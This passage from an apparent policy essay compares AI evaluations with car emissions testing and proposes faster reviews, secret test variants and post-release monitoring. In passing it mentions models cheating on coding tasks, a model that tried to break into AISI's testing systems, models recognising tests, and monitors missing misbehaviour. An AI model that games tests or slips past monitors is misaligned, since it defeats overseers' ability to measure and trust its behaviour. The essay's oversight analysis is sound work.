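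AI differs most clearly from cars on the fourth premise. Excess NOx harms people's health gradually, and each car adds a little. Regulators could act 13 years late and still prevent most of the harm that inaction would have caused. If an AI model helps someone carry out one very destructive attack, correcting the test a month later prevents only the next one. How much this matters depends on how likely such an attack is and whether it would need the model's help to succeed. People who think both are very unlikely can accept a lag of three releases much more easily.

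The main reply to the pessimists is that vehicle tests were also poor at first and improved because people used them. The first American mileage guide used the wrong test for half of all driving, and people learned how wrong it was only because the figures were published and drivers responded. The NEDC badly understated fuel use, but a decade of comparisons with drivers' records showed regulators which loopholes to close. The gap between official and actual fuel use was initially about a quarter as large for cars rated under the new test. On this view, it is better for developers to run a flawed evaluation now than to wait for a perfect one, because each use produces evidence for improving the next version.

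This is a good argument for running imperfect AI tests, but a weaker one for relying on them to decide whether to release a very capable model. Regulators were able to learn from millions of cars in ordinary use because each car did little harm and someone could measure its fuel use or exhaust. AI developers can learn the same way about common problems, such as models that cheat on coding tasks. For rare and severe harms, they have to learn from near misses, such as the model that tried to get into AISI's testing systems, and they can do this only if someone notices and reports them.

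The optimists are more convincing about public benchmarks and everyday misbehaviour, where flaws come to light and a quick correction is still useful. Few outsiders can look for flaws in dangerous capability evaluations, and a late correction there may be worth little, so the pessimists are more convincing about those.

### Reviews triggered by evidence

Existing rules schedule reviews at regular intervals. California's law requires one every year, and the EU's code calls for one at least every two years, although both reviews cover documents more than tests. If evidence of a flaw arrives at a random time, the next yearly review would be six months away on average, or 2.6 flagship releases. With a review every two years, the average delay would be a year, or 5.2 releases.

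A test owner could instead hold a review every three months and settle the changes a month beforehand. The wait would range from one to four months and average 2.5, just under the twelve weeks needed to match cars. But experts would have to do the work every quarter, even if nothing was wrong.

Another option is to start a review whenever someone publishes strong evidence that a test is flawed. The test's owner might have 30 days to accept or dispute the evidence and 60 days to correct the test. Missing a deadline needs to have a consequence. American agencies missed about half of the deadlines that Congress set for them, and usually nothing followed. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the rule could be that a developer may no longer use the test to show that a model is safe, and must apply the safeguards it would need if the model had the capability. The developer would then lose time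 by leaving the flaw in place.

The trigger's weak point is deciding which evidence is strong enough. When researchers criticised Arena, its operator disputed some of their claims and was right about at least one. A competitor could also use weak complaints to delay a rival's release. Someone independent would have to judge the evidence, and would need access to private tests. If that judgement took six months, the trigger would be no faster than the current system.

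### Unannounced variants

Developers can't prepare a model for tasks they have not seen. A tester could therefore keep part of a test secret and replace that part often. Kågeson made a similar proposal in 1998, which was to add random operating points to the European car test.

Keeping part of the test public as well would show how much a model has been tuned to it. If a model solves 80% of the public tasks and 60% of new ones of equal difficulty, the 20-point gap probably comes from memorization or preparation for the test. Comparing the two scores lets testers detect contamination without access to the model's training data.

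New tasks make results harder to compare, which is why vehicle regulators used fixed test cycles. Suppose two models are each tested on a different random set of 100 tasks, and each solves about 60%. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The two scores would have to differ by about 14 points before a tester could be reasonably confident that one model was better. With 1,000 tasks each, a difference of about four points would be enough, but the tester would have to write and check ten times as many tasks.

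This matters less for dangerous capability evaluations than for leaderboards. A developer deciding on safeguards needs to know whether a model can do something dangerous. A rough answer is often enough, and an exact ranking of models is of little use.

A model could recognise a test even if the tasks were secret, because a new task can still look artificial. A car might similarly detect a road test from the equipment it is carrying. Tasks built from records of real work should be harder to tell apart from ordinary use, but testers would need users' permission and would have to remove personal information. Outside testers also have to send their tasks to a model on the developer's computers, so the tasks stay secret only if the developer agrees not to keep them.

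### Monitoring after release

Monitoring models in ordinary use is the closest equivalent to measuring vehicle emissions on the road. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added monitoring for signs of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended) while the model works as an agent. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the checks can trigger a safety alert or stop a conversation for review.

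Such monitoring could provide the real-world measure that AI tests lack, at least for behaviour. If a model cheats in 1% of test tasks and monitoring detects cheating in 3% of similar real tasks, the developer has evidence of a gap. A popular model handles so many requests that the developer gets this evidence within weeks, whereas the EU's on-board fuel meters took about three years to produce their first published results.

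The checks run alongside the model's work, so they may catch a harmful action only after it has happened. They cover only certain requests to OpenAI's own service, and would not cover a model that someone runs from downloaded weights. A monitor can also miss misbehaviour, which makes the measured rate lower than the real one and the test look more accurate than it is. Monitoring provides little evidence about dangerous capabilities that nobody has tried to use.

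The developer also owns the monitor and the data. Outsiders could learn the size of the gap under the new CO2 test for cars because a European agency publishes the fuel meter readings. Developers could similarly report, for each model, how many tasks the monitor checked, how often it raised an alert, and how often a human reviewer agreed, without revealing any conversations. Outsiders could then compare those rates with the ones in the system card. They would still need to check the monitor from time to time, for example by having someone deliberately misuse the model and seeing whether the monitor raises an alert.
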